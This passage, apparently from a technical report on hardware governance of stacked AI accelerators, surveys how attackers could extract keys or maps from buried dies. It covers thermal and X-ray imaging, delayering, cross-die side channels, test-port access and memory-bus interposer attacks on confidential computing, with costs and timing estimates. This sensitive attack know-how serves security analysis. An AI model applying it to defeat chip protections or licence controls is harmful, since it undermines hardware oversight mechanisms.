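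In lock-in thermography, the analyst switches the current through a fault on and off at a steady rate while an infrared camera films the surface. Software keeps only the temperature changes that occur at this rate. Heat from a deeper fault takes longer to arrive, so the delay also indicates depth. Chinone and Tominaga note in *Innovative Thermal Approaches to Fault Isolation in Three-Dimensional Semiconductor Structures* (2025) that the rate is generally below 1 kHz because it must be less than half the camera's frame rate.

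The physics of heat makes this a poor way to read data. In silicon, a repeating change in temperature shrinks to about a third of its size over a distance of

μ = √(α / (π × f))

where f is the number of repetitions per second and α describes how fast heat spreads in silicon, about 90 mm² per second. At 1 kHz, μ is about 0.17 mm. An area that wide contains millions of transistors in a modern chip, and their heat blurs together. The analyst can still find the centre of a single hot spot more precisely than that, which is all that many fault searches need.

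Faster signals fade over even shorter distances. At 1 GHz, a typical processor speed, μ is only about 0.17 µm, so the heat from individual operations evens out long before it reaches the surface. Depth also weakens slow signals. Chinone and Tominaga give the thickness of an HBM stack as 0.7 mm. If the stack were solid silicon, less than 2% of a 1 kHz temperature change at the bottom would reach the top.

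An attacker could still make a chip repeat one operation for a long time and compare the average heat for different inputs. This might show which block handles a key, just as the heat maps in the phone study showed which blocks were active. Learning the key itself from these averages would be a side-channel attack and would require a lot of guesswork about what the chip was doing.

Magnetic imaging has a similar weakness. The field around a steady or slowly changing current passes through silicon and copper almost unaffected, so a sensor above the chip can map currents in buried wires. But a sensor 100 µm above the wires has trouble distinguishing those that are much less than 100 µm apart, and hybrid bonds are only a few micrometres apart.

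Terahertz reflectometry works more like radar along a wire. The analyst sends in a very short electrical pulse, and part of it bounces back wherever the wire is broken or touches something it shouldn't. The distance to the fault is

d = v × t / 2

where v is the speed of the pulse and t the time until the echo returns. At half the speed of light, a break 1 mm away returns an echo after about 13 picoseconds.

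With this method, the analyst doesn't need to see the fault but does have to touch one end of the wire. Links between dies often have no contact on the outside of the package. In *EOTPR Fine pitch probing for die-to-die interconnect failure analysis* (2025), analysts therefore had to expose the small bumps of such a link before they could test it. *Recent Developments in EOTPR Towards a Fully Automated Tool for High-Volume Failure Analysis* (White, Alton and colleagues, 2025) describes the technique as well established for faults in packages but comparatively little used inside dies. The echo shows the condition of the wire, not the data it normally carries.

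X-rays can image a stack without opening it. In a 90-minute X-ray scan, Zulkifli and colleagues found cracks a few micrometres wide in the micro-bumps under an HBM stack. Such images could help an attacker plan where to cut, but they show the metal and not the voltages on it.

Chambers describes a more ambitious use, in which a focused X-ray beam disturbs transistors while the chip runs a test. If the test result changes when the beam hits a certain spot, that spot matters to the fault. The slides show the beam aimed at two hybrid-bonded logic dies and give a projected resolution of about a micrometre even there. However, most of the disturbance persists after the beam moves on, which would make it difficult to repeat measurements on the same circuit.

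Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues have already used thermal laser stimulation, a fault-finding method, to recover keys from an FPGA's key memory. On that chip, the laser could heat individual memory cells through the back of the die.

In a stack, the upper die's metal would absorb or reflect much of the laser light, and the heat would then have to spread down to the lower die. The heat would also spread sideways, so if the target lies 20 µm below the heated spot, the warm area around it will be tens of micrometres wide and cover many memory cells at once. Chambers likewise reports that thermal laser stimulation is less successful farther from the top surface.

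| Method | What the analyst measures | Main limit in a stack | Use for recovering data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-in thermography | heat from a current switched on and off | blurs with depth; too slow to follow data | could show which blocks are active |
| Magnetic imaging | the field around a current | blurs with distance | could show which wires carry current |
| Terahertz reflectometry | echoes of a pulse sent along a wire | needs contact with the wire | none; it tests the wire itself |
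| X-ray imaging | the shape of the metal | shows structure, not voltage | a map for planning an attack |
| Focused X-ray disturbance | changes in how the chip behaves | most of the disturbance persists | no known case |
| Thermal laser stimulation | changes in current or voltage as a spot warms | works less well with depth | keys from a single-die FPGA; no known case in a buried die |

The last two methods seem most worth watching because they act on a chosen spot while the chip runs. A focused X-ray beam could be especially important if it reaches the resolution Chambers hopes for, because it would pass through wiring that blocks infrared light. An attacker would still need a way to infer a stored bit from the chip's response.

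### Designing the access back in

Chip makers need to see inside their products, because a maker that can't find the cause of a defect will keep producing faulty chips. Stacking makes each faulty chip more expensive, since a single bad die can ruin several good ones. Companies that sell stacked accelerators therefore have a strong reason to weaken the barrier that stacking creates to inspection.

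In *Comprehensive Fault Isolation Technologies*, presented at a conference in November 2025, Senger, Posada and colleagues describe a new procedure for finding faults in Intel chips with power wiring on the back. It combines newer probing tools, better sample preparation and more detailed electrical tests. The paper's summary gives no success rates, so it is unclear how much access Intel has regained.

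The same conference took "Design for Analysis" as its theme for October 2026 and, in Electronic Device Failure Analysis, invited papers on standard ways to debug stacked dies and back-side power. Leaders of the industry's failure-analysis roadmap have come from AMD, Intel, Nvidia and Samsung (Electronic Device Failure Analysis, 2025). Standard methods would probably lead to standard equipment, which attackers could buy or rent, as they do laser microscopes today.

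Chambers also asks chip designers to make signals easier to reach, for example with "signal risers", which presumably bring a buried signal up to where a probe can reach it. Risers would give a real advantage to an attacker who has worked out the layout. The maker can lock a test mode before selling the chip, but a riser or a window in the metal stays usable in every unit unless the maker builds it only into test versions.

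At the 2025 meeting, security and debugging engineers debated how analysts could get past a chip's protective firmware without weakening it for everyone. One option was override paths that the maker controls. An accelerator maker could similarly offer analysts risers and overrides for the compute circuits but leave them out around the keys. Defects there would then be much harder to diagnose.

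## Taking stacks apart layer by layer and imaging them

Most of the difficulty in the phone experiment was keeping the processor running. An attacker who wants a static secret, or just a map of the circuit, can work on a dead chip.

The standard way to map a chip is delayering. An analyst removes one level of wiring, photographs the surface underneath with an electron microscope, and repeats this down to the transistors. Software then aligns the pictures and traces each wire from level to level. In the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*, physicist Mirko Holler calls this a complex and delicate process. *Physical Assurance for Heterogeneous Integration*, by Xi, Khan and colleagues, describes full reverse engineering as very expensive and slow work for specialists.

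### Grinding through the upper die

Removing the bulk of the silicon can be quick. In *Correlative Workflows for Advanced Packaging Failure Analysis*, the microscope maker ZEISS compares three ways to remove a cubic millimetre of silicon. A laser with extremely short pulses takes 30 minutes, a xenon ion beam 17 days and a gallium ion beam 116 days. A 100 mm² upper die, 50 µm thick, contains 5 mm³ of silicon, so at that rate the laser would remove it in about two and a half hours.

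ZEISS also used the laser on a stack, to reach a 5 µm void in a micro-bump beneath a top die 725 µm thick. It located the void with an X-ray scan, cut a pit about 0.9 mm wide with the laser, and polished the last stretch with an ion beam. The cutting and polishing took 51 minutes. ZEISS sells the instrument, and cutting to one known spot is much easier than exposing a whole die evenly.

Exposing a whole level of wiring takes more care. Xi and colleagues describe how to reach the transistors from the back. Milling thins the silicon to 10 µm, polishing thins it to 1 µm, and an ion beam removes the rest. The polished surface has to be level to within 100 nm, or the microscope images several layers at once and the software makes mistakes. Across a die 6 mm wide, like AMD's first V-Cache die, that is one part in 60,000.

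Stacked dies are harder to remove layer by layer because they are thin and bend. If a die bows by 2 µm and the analyst polishes it flat, the polished surface cuts across 2 µm of the die's depth, twenty times the 0.1 µm tolerance, so a single image shows different levels of wiring at the centre and the edges. An etch that follows the curve would help, but copper and insulator dissolve at different rates, which creates new unevenness.

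*Decapsulation of 3D multi-die stacked package*, by Kor, Liu and colleagues, reports that packages warp and dies crack as analysts work down through a stack of four dies. Cracks are common enough that *Backside Analysis–Driven Root Cause Confirmation of Sample FA Cases* (2026) is about distinguishing cracks that were already in a stacked die from those the analysis caused. Acid can also etch too far in packages with three levels of dies. *Innovative Decapsulation Methodology for Multi-Stacked Die Devices* (2026) describes using a laser to open a cavity first, which cut the time in acid by 98.9% and ended the damage to the bond pads. The reported saving was $3,474 a year, which suggests that opening these packages is routine laboratory work.

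A hybrid bond adds a different problem because no glue or gap marks where one die ends, and the joined pads are another level of copper. An analyst who grinds past them loses the record of which wire above met which wire below. That matters if the designer split a circuit between the dies, but the analyst can recover the record from a second chip or an X-ray scan made beforehand.

### Coming in from the other side

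The attacker may not have to go through the upper die. Each die in a two-die stack has one outer face, and if the chip is already dead, the attacker can remove the power connections on the underside. To reach the I/O dies of an AMD MI300, the attacker could remove the interposer and micro-bumps from below, leaving the compute dies in place as a stiff backing. If the I/O dies lie front side down, as seems likely, the attacker would then start at their top level of wiring, as with any other chip.

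So for a static secret, neither die in a two-die stack is really buried. Only the middle dies of a taller stack are.

Flash memory analysts already work this way. Some makers put the control logic under the memory array or bond it to the array, and the logic gets harder to reach from the front as they add memory layers. *A Direct Backside Approach Failure Analysis in High-Layer-Count 3D Flash Memory* (2026) describes grinding in from the back instead. The analysts use ion-beam marks and infrared microscopy to find the right place before they thin the silicon.

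Stacked image sensors have a similar layout, with a die of pixels over a die of logic. *Chip Scale Packaged, Stacked Imaging Sensor Functional Failure Analysis Through Chip Repackaging* (2026) examines faults in the logic die that appear only when the sensor runs on its own circuit board. The pixel die blocks the view from above, so the analysts need to expose the logic die from its back and put the chip in a new package. This work is also relevant to secrets in a running chip, since the analysts aim to observe a lower die in operation. An accelerator would be much harder to repackage because it draws far more current through its underside.

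### What teardown companies have published

Commercial teardowns show that analysts can take hybrid-bonded products apart. TechInsights' *AMD Ryzen 9 7950X3D 3D Vertical Cache TSMC N7HPC FinFET Process* analyzes the floorplan of the cache die that AMD bonds to a processor die. TechInsights' *AMD Ryzen 9 7950X3D Advanced Packaging Process Flow Analysis* (2025) follows the same product's assembly from wafer cutting to the finished package and gives critical dimensions. An analyst can get such dimensions by cutting vertically through the stack, without separating the dies.

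Neither report proves that anyone has ground through a hybrid bond and mapped the die below, because the cache die is the upper one. That step is also unnecessary on the 7950X3D. Its package holds two processor dies with the same markings, and only one has a cache die on top, so anyone who wants the layout of the covered die can image the uncovered one instead.

TechInsights has also analysed the floorplan of AMD's MI300X. Its I/O dies lie under compute dies, so anyone mapping them would have to work from below or through the bond. A floorplan shows where the caches, cores and interfaces are but doesn't trace every gate. An attacker could use it to narrow the search for a key, but would then need finer images of a small area.

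### X-rays through a whole package

X-ray tomography combines X-ray images taken from many angles into a three-dimensional image made of small cubes called voxels. A feature usually has to span at least two voxels to be visible.

Laboratory instruments can already image the inside of accelerator packages. ZEISS imaged a 55 mm AI package, intact except for its lid, and resolved its 25 µm micro-bumps at a voxel size of 1.8 µm. *Fast and high-resolution X-ray nano tomography for failure analysis in advanced packaging* (Dreier, Nilsson and Hållstedt, 2025) reports a 30-second overview scan of an HBM stack at 2.6 µm, followed by a scan of a chosen region at 600 nm. All three authors work for Excillum, a Swedish maker of X-ray sources.

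Excillum has since imaged a hybrid bond in a product. In *High-Resolution 3D X-Ray Imaging of Hybrid Bonding*, Dreier, Nilsson and Tanaka (2026) cut a cylinder about 500 µm wide from a Ryzen 7 5800X3D, one of AMD's first processors with V-Cache, and scanned it in 2.9 hours with 200 nm voxels. The copper pads between the dies are 3 µm wide, so each spans about 15 voxels, and the team could measure individual bonds. In *X-ray Imaging Breakthroughs for Hybrid Bonding Inspection*, Hållstedt (2026) adds that the wiring layers around the bond are becoming visible.

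The cylinder was necessary because tomography rotates the sample very close to the X-ray source. Laminography doesn't need one because it tilts a flat sample, so the beam never crosses the sample's full width. Dreier and colleagues scanned the same kind of processor this way with 150 nm voxels and got similar image quality. The exposures alone add up to eight hours. Before scanning, they cut the processor out of its package and removed the circuit board from its back, so it could not have run afterwards without new connections, although they call the method fully non-destructive.

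Laboratory scans can resolve finer detail, but they take more preparation or more time. *Correlative X-ray Nanotomography and FIB-SEM Microscopy for Hybrid Bond Failure Analysis* (2025) reports a resolution of 50 nm on suitably prepared samples and uses software to cut the long scan times by a factor of four. In *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* (2023), Levine, Alpert and colleagues imaged part of a 130 nm chip without cutting it out, but they had to add a platinum layer to the wafer itself to generate the X-rays. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) resolved 160 nm chip features. An earlier detector in the same instrument had needed about 240 hours to scan the same region.

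An attacker could use these images to find the bonds, TSVs and thick upper wires. The lowest wires in a modern chip are tens of nanometres apart, too close for most laboratory instruments to distinguish.

### Imaging the finest wires

The best X-ray images come from synchrotrons, large facilities that produce very intense beams. X-ray lenses aren't good enough to form images this fine, so researchers use ptychography, which replaces the lens with computation. They move the sample through the beam in small steps so that neighbouring illuminated spots overlap. At each step a detector records the pattern of scattered X-rays, and an algorithm then searches for the structure that fits all the patterns.

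In 2017, a team at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland used X-rays to map the wiring in part of an Intel processor. Levi and Aeppli (2022) write in *The Naked Chip* that the processor cost about $50 in a local shop. The X-rays did not damage the sample, but the team first had to cut a pillar about 10 µm wide out of the chip.

Two years later the researchers switched to laminography and mounted a whole 16 nm chip. According to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *3D imaging for planar samples with zooming*, they scanned an overview of 300 by 300 µm, then picked a spot 40 µm wide and imaged it at 18.9 nm without further preparation. The overview took 30 hours and the detailed scan took 60, according to Levi and Aeppli. In another test, the researchers put a small flaw into the design file and compared it with the chip's scan. The difference was immediately obvious, so inspectors could use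 the same method to check that nobody had altered a licensing circuit.

*High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and Diaz, 2024) reports imaging a commercial 7 nm chip at 4 nm resolution, which was fine enough to make out individual transistors. The main obstacle had been a slight wobble of the beam, so the team replaced each long exposure with many short ones, sorted them by beam position, and added up the ones that matched. The sample was again a pillar, less than 5 µm across. Data collection took 40 hours, but a synchrotron upgrade could in theory cut that to one hour, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024).

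All these regions are tiny compared with an accelerator. Electronic Design's *Seeing the Unseen in 3D-Stacked Semiconductors* describes the two dies in Nvidia's B100 as reticle-sized, meaning each fills the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, usually 26 by 33 mm (858 mm²). The last column of the table gives the estimated time one instrument would take to cover that area at each experiment's rate. The estimate for the 2.9-hour scan assumes that the scan covered the full width of the cylinder.

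| Method | Detail | Region | Time | Stack tested? | Time for 858 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tomography of HBM | 600 nm voxels | part of a stack | 30 s for the overview | yes, micro-bumps | no estimate |
| Laboratory tomography of V-Cache | 200 nm voxels | cylinder 500 µm wide | 2.9 hours | yes, hybrid bond | 1.5 years |
| Laboratory laminography of V-Cache | 150 nm voxels | part of the stack | 8 hours | yes, hybrid bond | no estimate |
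| Ptychographic laminography, overview | 500 nm | 300 × 300 µm | 30 hours | no | 33 years |
| Ptychographic laminography, close-up | 19 nm | 40 µm wide | 60 hours | no | 4,700 years |
| Ptychographic tomography | 4 nm | pillar under 5 µm wide | 40 hours | no | at least 200,000 years |

An attacker who knows roughly where to look has much less to image. A security block 0.1 mm on a side has room for about a million transistors in an advanced process. Covering it at 19 nm resolution would take eight close-up scans, or 20 days of beam time. Covering it at 4 nm would take more than two years at the 2024 rate, but about three weeks if each scan could be cut to an hour.

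Levi and Aeppli expect better sources and optics to eventually increase the X-ray flux 10,000-fold. If scan times fell in proportion, the 4,700 years in the table would shrink to about six months. In USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024), Levi sees no real barrier to offering non-destructive reverse engineering as a service after "a few upgrades". But in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025), Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, including Levi, write that such methods are still too slow for large-scale inspection of chips.

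None of these ptychography experiments used a stack, and the extra thickness would matter. The fraction of X-rays that gets through is roughly

T = e^(−L / Λ)

where L is the length of the path through the silicon and Λ the penetration depth, about 30 µm for the X-rays in the Swiss experiments. If tilting the chip doubles the path, a die 50 µm thick lets through about 4% of the beam. Two such dies let through 0.1%.

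Higher-energy X-rays would get through more easily, since absorption in silicon falls roughly with the cube of the photon energy. *BeST* (2026), a paper on image reconstruction, includes a scan of a 40 nm microcontroller at about twice the photon energy of the Swiss work. At that energy the penetration depth should be close to 280 µm, and about half the beam would cross both dies. However, contrast is weaker, so exposures have to be longer. The microcontroller was a single die, and the researchers still thinned it from the back.

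The depth that stays in focus also shrinks at finer resolution, falling to a quarter when the smallest visible detail is halved. Aidukas and colleagues used computation to extend this depth about tenfold, but a 50 µm die is still at least ten times as thick as the pillar they imaged at 4 nm. An attacker would therefore probably cut a sample out of the buried die, in which case the stack would hinder only the cutting.

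### Which secrets show up in an image

A good enough image shows any data that the maker built into the wiring. Read-only memory made this way stores each bit as the presence or absence of a contact or transistor. Its contents are the same in every chip of the model, so all of them share any key stored there.

A fuse that burns through a thin wire leaves a gap that may be visible. In an antifuse, a high voltage instead opens a conducting path through an insulator only a few nanometres thick. That path is hard to see in an ordinary image of the layout. An electron microscope may still reveal it, since metal connected to the silicon below often looks brighter or darker than isolated metal.

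Flash memory stores bits as trapped charge, which a picture of the structure doesn't show. Xi and colleagues warn that X-rays can corrupt stored data, so a scan made to plan the attack might erase the secret. An attacker with several chips can avoid this by scanning one and attacking another.

None of the delayering and X-ray work described here recovered a key. The memory readouts described earlier, from battery-backed key memory in an FPGA and from flash in a microcontroller, used powered chips. The case that a determined analyst could read a key from an unpowered stack therefore depends on what the images can resolve. That case is strong for wiring and weaker for antifuses and flash.

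Keys held only in powered memory are lost when the power is cut, before grinding starts. Aidukas and colleagues mention imaging chips in operation as a future possibility, but their method maps material, and storing a bit moves only a small amount of charge.

Imaging also reveals little about keys that a chip derives from its own manufacturing variations. In one common design, the key depends on whether each of many memory cells settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on. The cells look identical in the layout, and the outcome depends mostly on tiny differences between transistors that even a 4 nm image won't reliably show. If the maker encrypts the stored keys with such a derived key, an attacker who images the fuses gets only the encrypted version.

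### What one destroyed chip reveals about the others

All chips of a model share a layout, so a map made by taking one apart applies to the rest. The attacker may not have to make the map, since teardown companies sell some of them.

The map is most useful against a chip that has to keep running. Someone who has traced the upper die knows which connections across the bond matter and where a hole would do the least damage. The map also shows which register receives the key, and whether the lower die waits for a reply from the upper one before loading the key. Without the map, an attacker would have to learn each of these things by experimenting on live chips.

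A maker can't easily change the layout from one unit to the next, because that would take new masks. It can vary only what it programs into a chip after manufacture. An adversary's old map won't match a new generation's layout, but it still applies to the accelerators the adversary already has.

If every chip has its own key, the attacker gets no keys from the map beyond any that were readable in the destroyed unit. The attacker could still use a signing key from that unit to sign false reports, even after the accelerator has been destroyed.

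## Signals that leave the stack without being probed inside it

An attacker can sometimes learn what happens inside a chip without opening it. A working die draws power, gives off heat and exchanges data with the rest of the machine, and each can reveal something about what it is computing. Since the 1990s, attackers have extracted keys from smart cards by recording how much current the cards drew. Stacking another die on top of the circuit doesn't prevent this, because the current still enters through the package's pins.

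### How one die can pick up another's activity

Stacked dies often share some of their power wiring, and all wiring has resistance. When one die draws more current, the supply voltage of the others drops by about

ΔV = R × ΔI

where R is the resistance of the shared wiring and ΔI the change in current. A circuit that measures its own supply voltage can therefore record some of the activity in another die. The effect is weaker if the maker gives each die a separate supply.

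A small security circuit in a large accelerator would cause only a tiny drop. Suppose its current varies by 1 milliampere depending on the key, while the rest of the chip's current varies randomly by 1 ampere. The noise is then a thousand times as strong as the signal, so averaging a million recordings would make them equal, and averaging a hundred million would make the signal ten times as strong as the noise. At a thousand signatures per second, collecting a hundred million recordings would take about 28 hours. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that limiting how often the chip uses its key would be a simple defence. If the chip signed at most one report a minute, and the limit held across restarts, collecting even a million recordings would take almost two years.

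Heat also passes between dies, but too slowly to reveal individual operations, so a temperature sensor in the next die could probably detect only when a block is busy. Heat could also carry commands. Knechtel and colleagues cite research on malicious circuits in 3D chips that stay inactive until the temperature triggers them.

Di Natale, Rabache and colleagues (2026), in *Spying Across Chiplets*, studied whether one die could steal a key from another through electromagnetic coupling. In their scenario, an attacker controls a communication die in the package and uses its antenna, or a similar contactless interface, to pick up signals from a neighbouring die. The abstract says that they assessed the attack "experimentally", but they simulated all of it.

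The simulated victim is a small piece of the AES encryption method in 130 nm technology. It combines an 8-bit input x with an 8-bit key k and looks up the result in a fixed table S, which gives

v = S(x ⊕ k)

The researchers ran the circuit once for each of the 256 possible inputs and recorded its supply current. For every possible key, they predicted how many bits of v would be 1 for each input, then checked which key's predictions best matched the currents. The correct key's predictions were clearly the best match. This kind of attack is powerful because it works on one byte at a time, so a 16-byte AES key takes only 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of up to 2¹²⁸.

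Di Natale and colleagues then fed the recorded currents into a model of two dies facing each other across a 20 µm air gap. They tried two kinds of probe on the observing die:

- **Metal plate.** A plate 50 µm on a side picked up mainly how quickly the victim's current was changing. After the researchers added up the successive samples to approximate the original current, the attack found the key again.
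- **Metal line.** A line 1 mm long, running parallel to the victim's power line, picked up a more complicated mixture. The key was visible only at the very end of the recording, when the output of the table switched.

The simulation made the attack easier than it would be in a product. Nothing else ran beside the victim circuit, and its power wiring was a single line without the capacitors that designers add to smooth the supply. Di Natale and colleagues write that their results prove only that some signal can leak from the supply line, and they urge caution about the signal's strength and quality.

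Coupling across a face-to-face hybrid bond could be at least four times as strong as in the simulation, because the bond is 5 µm high or less and the signal that a plate picks up is roughly inversely proportional to distance. In a face-to-back stack like the MI300's, the lower die's silicon lies between its wiring and the die above, which would probably weaken the signal.

An accelerator's owner would also have trouble adding an observing die to the stack, because the maker bonds the stack at the factory. Using circuits that are already there would be easier. Di Natale and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers built sensors from an FPGA's configurable logic and recovered secrets from another part of the same chip. Later work used one chip to observe another on the same board. An accelerator's owner can't build new sensors in it, but it already has many that report temperature,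 power and performance.

Nvidia restricts such readings in its confidential computing mode, which is meant to keep a customer's data secret from whoever operates the machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, write that the mode disables performance counters and limits the server's management controller to basic health information. But the operator can switch the mode off, so a licensing scheme would need similar restrictions that the owner can't remove.

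### Whether a stack hides its own leakage

Stacking may also make side channels harder to use. Knechtel (2021), in *Hardware Security for and beyond CMOS Technology*, expects signals from 3D chips to be noisier because more circuits are active in the same space. He cites a study that found that power noise from the different dies overlaps, so someone measuring the total current sees a mixture. The study also proposes randomly changing which supply lines feed the encryption circuits.

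Knechtel describes two ways to disguise the heat pattern of a chip's operations. The chip can run dummy operations, but these add heat to a stack that is already hard to cool. Alternatively, the designer can position the blocks and TSVs so that heat from sensitive circuits blends in with the rest, which also lowered the peak temperature, at least in the researchers' model.

Knechtel mentions no fabricated chip that uses any of these masking schemes, so the evidence for them is no better than the evidence that one stacked die can be used to spy on another. Measurements on real stacks could favour the attacker or the defender.

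Noise from other dies is also a poor defence against the accelerator's owner, who can remove most of it by leaving the compute dies idle while the security circuit works. In the example above, reducing the random variation from 1 ampere to 10 milliamperes would cut the number of recordings needed by a factor of 10,000 and the time from 28 hours to 10 seconds. Dummy activity generated by the security circuit itself would be more useful because the owner couldn't turn it off.

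Stacking can also help by reducing how much some countermeasures slow a chip. Programs sometimes leak secrets through timing, since data in a cache arrives faster than data from memory. Knechtel cites a cache design that removes entries at random and varies its response times to disguise the difference. It slowed an ordinary flat chip considerably, but the 3D version was faster than the usual design. The protection comes from the cache design, though, so a stack without it would still leak secrets through timing.

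### The way in for testers

Makers have to test dies before stacking them and again afterwards, when most no longer connect directly to the package's pins. IEEE 1838, a 2019 industry standard, defines a common way to reach those dies. It extends JTAG, the older standard for testing chips through a few dedicated pins.

Under IEEE 1838, each die has a test port on the side that leads to the package's pins. If another die sits beyond it, a second port connects to that die. Test commands and data pass through the stack one bit at a time, and a configuration register in each die controls whether they continue to the next. A ring of test registers around each die's circuits lets engineers isolate the die and test either its interior or its connections to a neighbour. Makers can add a wider path for faster tests.

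Many chips also have a test mode that links their internal registers into long chains so that a tester can shift out the contents bit by bit. If a register still holds a key, the key comes out with the other data. An attacker who can enable this mode doesn't need a microscope, and the number of dies covering the target makes little difference.

Burying a die in a stack may even put it closer to the test pins. In AMD's MI300 series, the I/O dies lie between the compute dies and the package's connections. If the test path follows the same order, a tester reaches the I/O dies first, even though they are hidden from light.

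IEEE 1838 specifies how to reach a die but lets the maker decide who may do so. A good lock would open the test port only to someone who answers a cryptographic challenge correctly. The chip would need only a public key to check the answer, as in Petrie's licensing design. It should also erase the secrets it is using before it enters test mode. Each die needs its own lock, because an attacker who has exposed connections inside the stack could bypass a single lock in the lowest die.

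A maker could also blow a fuse to close the port permanently before selling the chip. This is simpler, but the maker then can't use the port to diagnose chips that customers send back, and an attacker with an ion beam might be able to reconnect the port.

Research on locks for stacked dies is still fairly new. Di Natale and colleagues cite a 2025 scheme that encrypts test data and detects changes to it. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, Nvidia's GPUs disable JTAG access in confidential mode. A governance mechanism would need JTAG access disabled in every mode, as with the performance counters.

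### Memory on the board

Data is easier to reach once it leaves the package. A server's main memory usually sits on removable modules, and an attacker can place a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its socket. The interposer inside a package is a different part, although it also carries signals between chips.

Processor makers already use confidential computing to protect against this kind of access. Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP keep a program's data encrypted whenever it is outside the processor. The processor also signs an attestation report that lists the active protections for the customer. As with licence enforcement, the party with physical access may be the attacker.

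Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that an observer could learn which parts of memory a program used and when, because the data was encrypted but the addresses were not. Defenders could still argue that such attacks required a well-equipped laboratory, since earlier work put the cost of a setup at around $170,000.

Three attacks published in 2025 made that argument much weaker. In WireTap, which Intel describes as passive, researchers read encrypted data from the memory bus and exploited deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. If the data has only a few possible values, an observer can build a dictionary of their encrypted forms. Battering RAM, which Intel describes as active, redirects memory addresses so that the attacker can read and write protected memory. The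 Hacker News (2025) quotes Battering RAM's developers as saying that their device behaves normally while the machine starts and passes all its checks, then becomes malicious at the flip of a switch.

Both attacks worked on DDR4 memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the passive method to the newer DDR5 with second-hand equipment and simple soldering tools, and could determine an Intel signing key from a single signature. This is far more effective than averaging millions of noisy power measurements, because the memory bus carries clean digital signals.

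| Attack | Memory | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | under $50 | read and write access to memory protected by SGX; also breaks SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4 | about $1,000 | SGX keys that sign reports |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | under $1,000 | Intel keys that sign SGX and TDX reports; signing keys from a program protected by SEV-SNP |

The costs for Battering RAM and WireTap come from eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*. KU Leuven, the university where some of Battering RAM's developers work, similarly puts the price of their device at less than 50 euros. These figures cover equipment but not the researchers' time and expertise, which probably cost much more. Once someone has worked out the method, though, others can repeat it with far less effort.

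Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that TEE.fail also requires the attacker to compromise the core of the operating system. This requirement is an obstacle for an intruder in a data centre but not for the machine's owner, who installs the operating system.

Intel and AMD don't dispute the results, but they exclude these attacks from the protection they promise. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation. In an October 2025 notice, Intel said the researchers had extended WireTap to its 4th and 5th generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, and kept its position that such attacks are out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, an update can't change the memory encryption of existing processors. They add that the server version has weaker protections than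 the earlier version for personal computers so that it can cover up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 MB.

Some services have responded by checking that a processor is in a trusted data centre before giving it secrets. Chuang and colleagues consider this a useful defence. However, it works by refusing to trust machines held by a possible adversary, so it can't make an accelerator trustworthy after an adversary has obtained it.

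Researchers have since used interposers on other connections. *Hello Again* (2026) describes a custom board on the link between a PC's processor and the flash chip that stores its firmware. The board targets counters meant to stop an attacker from restoring an older state of the machine. An accelerator that kept its licence allowance in an external memory chip would depend on similar counters. An attacker who could restore an earlier allowance could use it again without learning any key.

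### Memory inside the package

Nvidia's H100 relies on its package to protect the memory inside. Nvidia's *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Secure and Trustworthy AI*, written when confidential computing on the H100 was in early access, says that the on-package HBM "is considered secure against everyday physical attack tools and is not encrypted". The customer's data and model are therefore unencrypted in HBM, even in confidential mode.

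The GPU encrypts data where it leaves the package for the processor. According to ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, only certain transfer engines may write outside the GPU's protected memory region, and they encrypt everything they send there. However, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of Nvidia's design, found that while the contents of messages between the processor and the GPU are encrypted, the information that organises the message queue isn't.

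Speed is a likely reason for leaving HBM unencrypted. Nvidia says confidential mode doesn't reduce memory bandwidth, but transfers between the CPU and the GPU drop to roughly 4 gigabytes per second because the CPU has to encrypt them. HBM moves several hundred times as much data per second. Dedicated encryption circuits could be much faster than software on a CPU, but they would still take up space and use power, and they might add delay.

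It is less clear what newer products do. Nvidia now promotes confidential computing on its Blackwell GPUs for production use. In a white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur report that Blackwell encrypts NVLink, the connection between GPUs, which Hopper leaves unencrypted. They don't name HBM when they describe the protections. They mention keys that encrypt "GPU memories" in one sentence, but this could refer to data on its way to or from the GPU.

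The package does make access much harder. A memory module plugs into a socket designed for easy removal, and its connector has 64 main data lines. An HBM stack has 1,024, which run through micro-bumps and fine wires inside the package. An attacker would have to take the package apart to insert a circuit board into that connection. Even with socketed memory, recording all of a server's memory traffic would be a much larger job than capturing one key, because the setup Chuang and colleagues used could observe only one memory channel at a time.

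Nvidia promises protection only from everyday tools, and the white paper puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. An attacker with a failure analysis laboratory has better tools. Biswas and colleagues cleared a path to the interposer's surface in an older Nvidia accelerator, and Deric and colleagues read die-to-die drivers with a laser. If someone combined such methods on an H100, they would not need to decrypt the data crossing to the HBM. A licensing scheme that kept keys or usage records in the HBM would therefore depend entirely on the package to protect them.

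The H100 is also an example of relying on packaging in general, since no other die covers its GPU die. Nvidia evidently considers even this good enough for commercial customers, who mostly worry about a dishonest cloud operator.

### Going around the barrier

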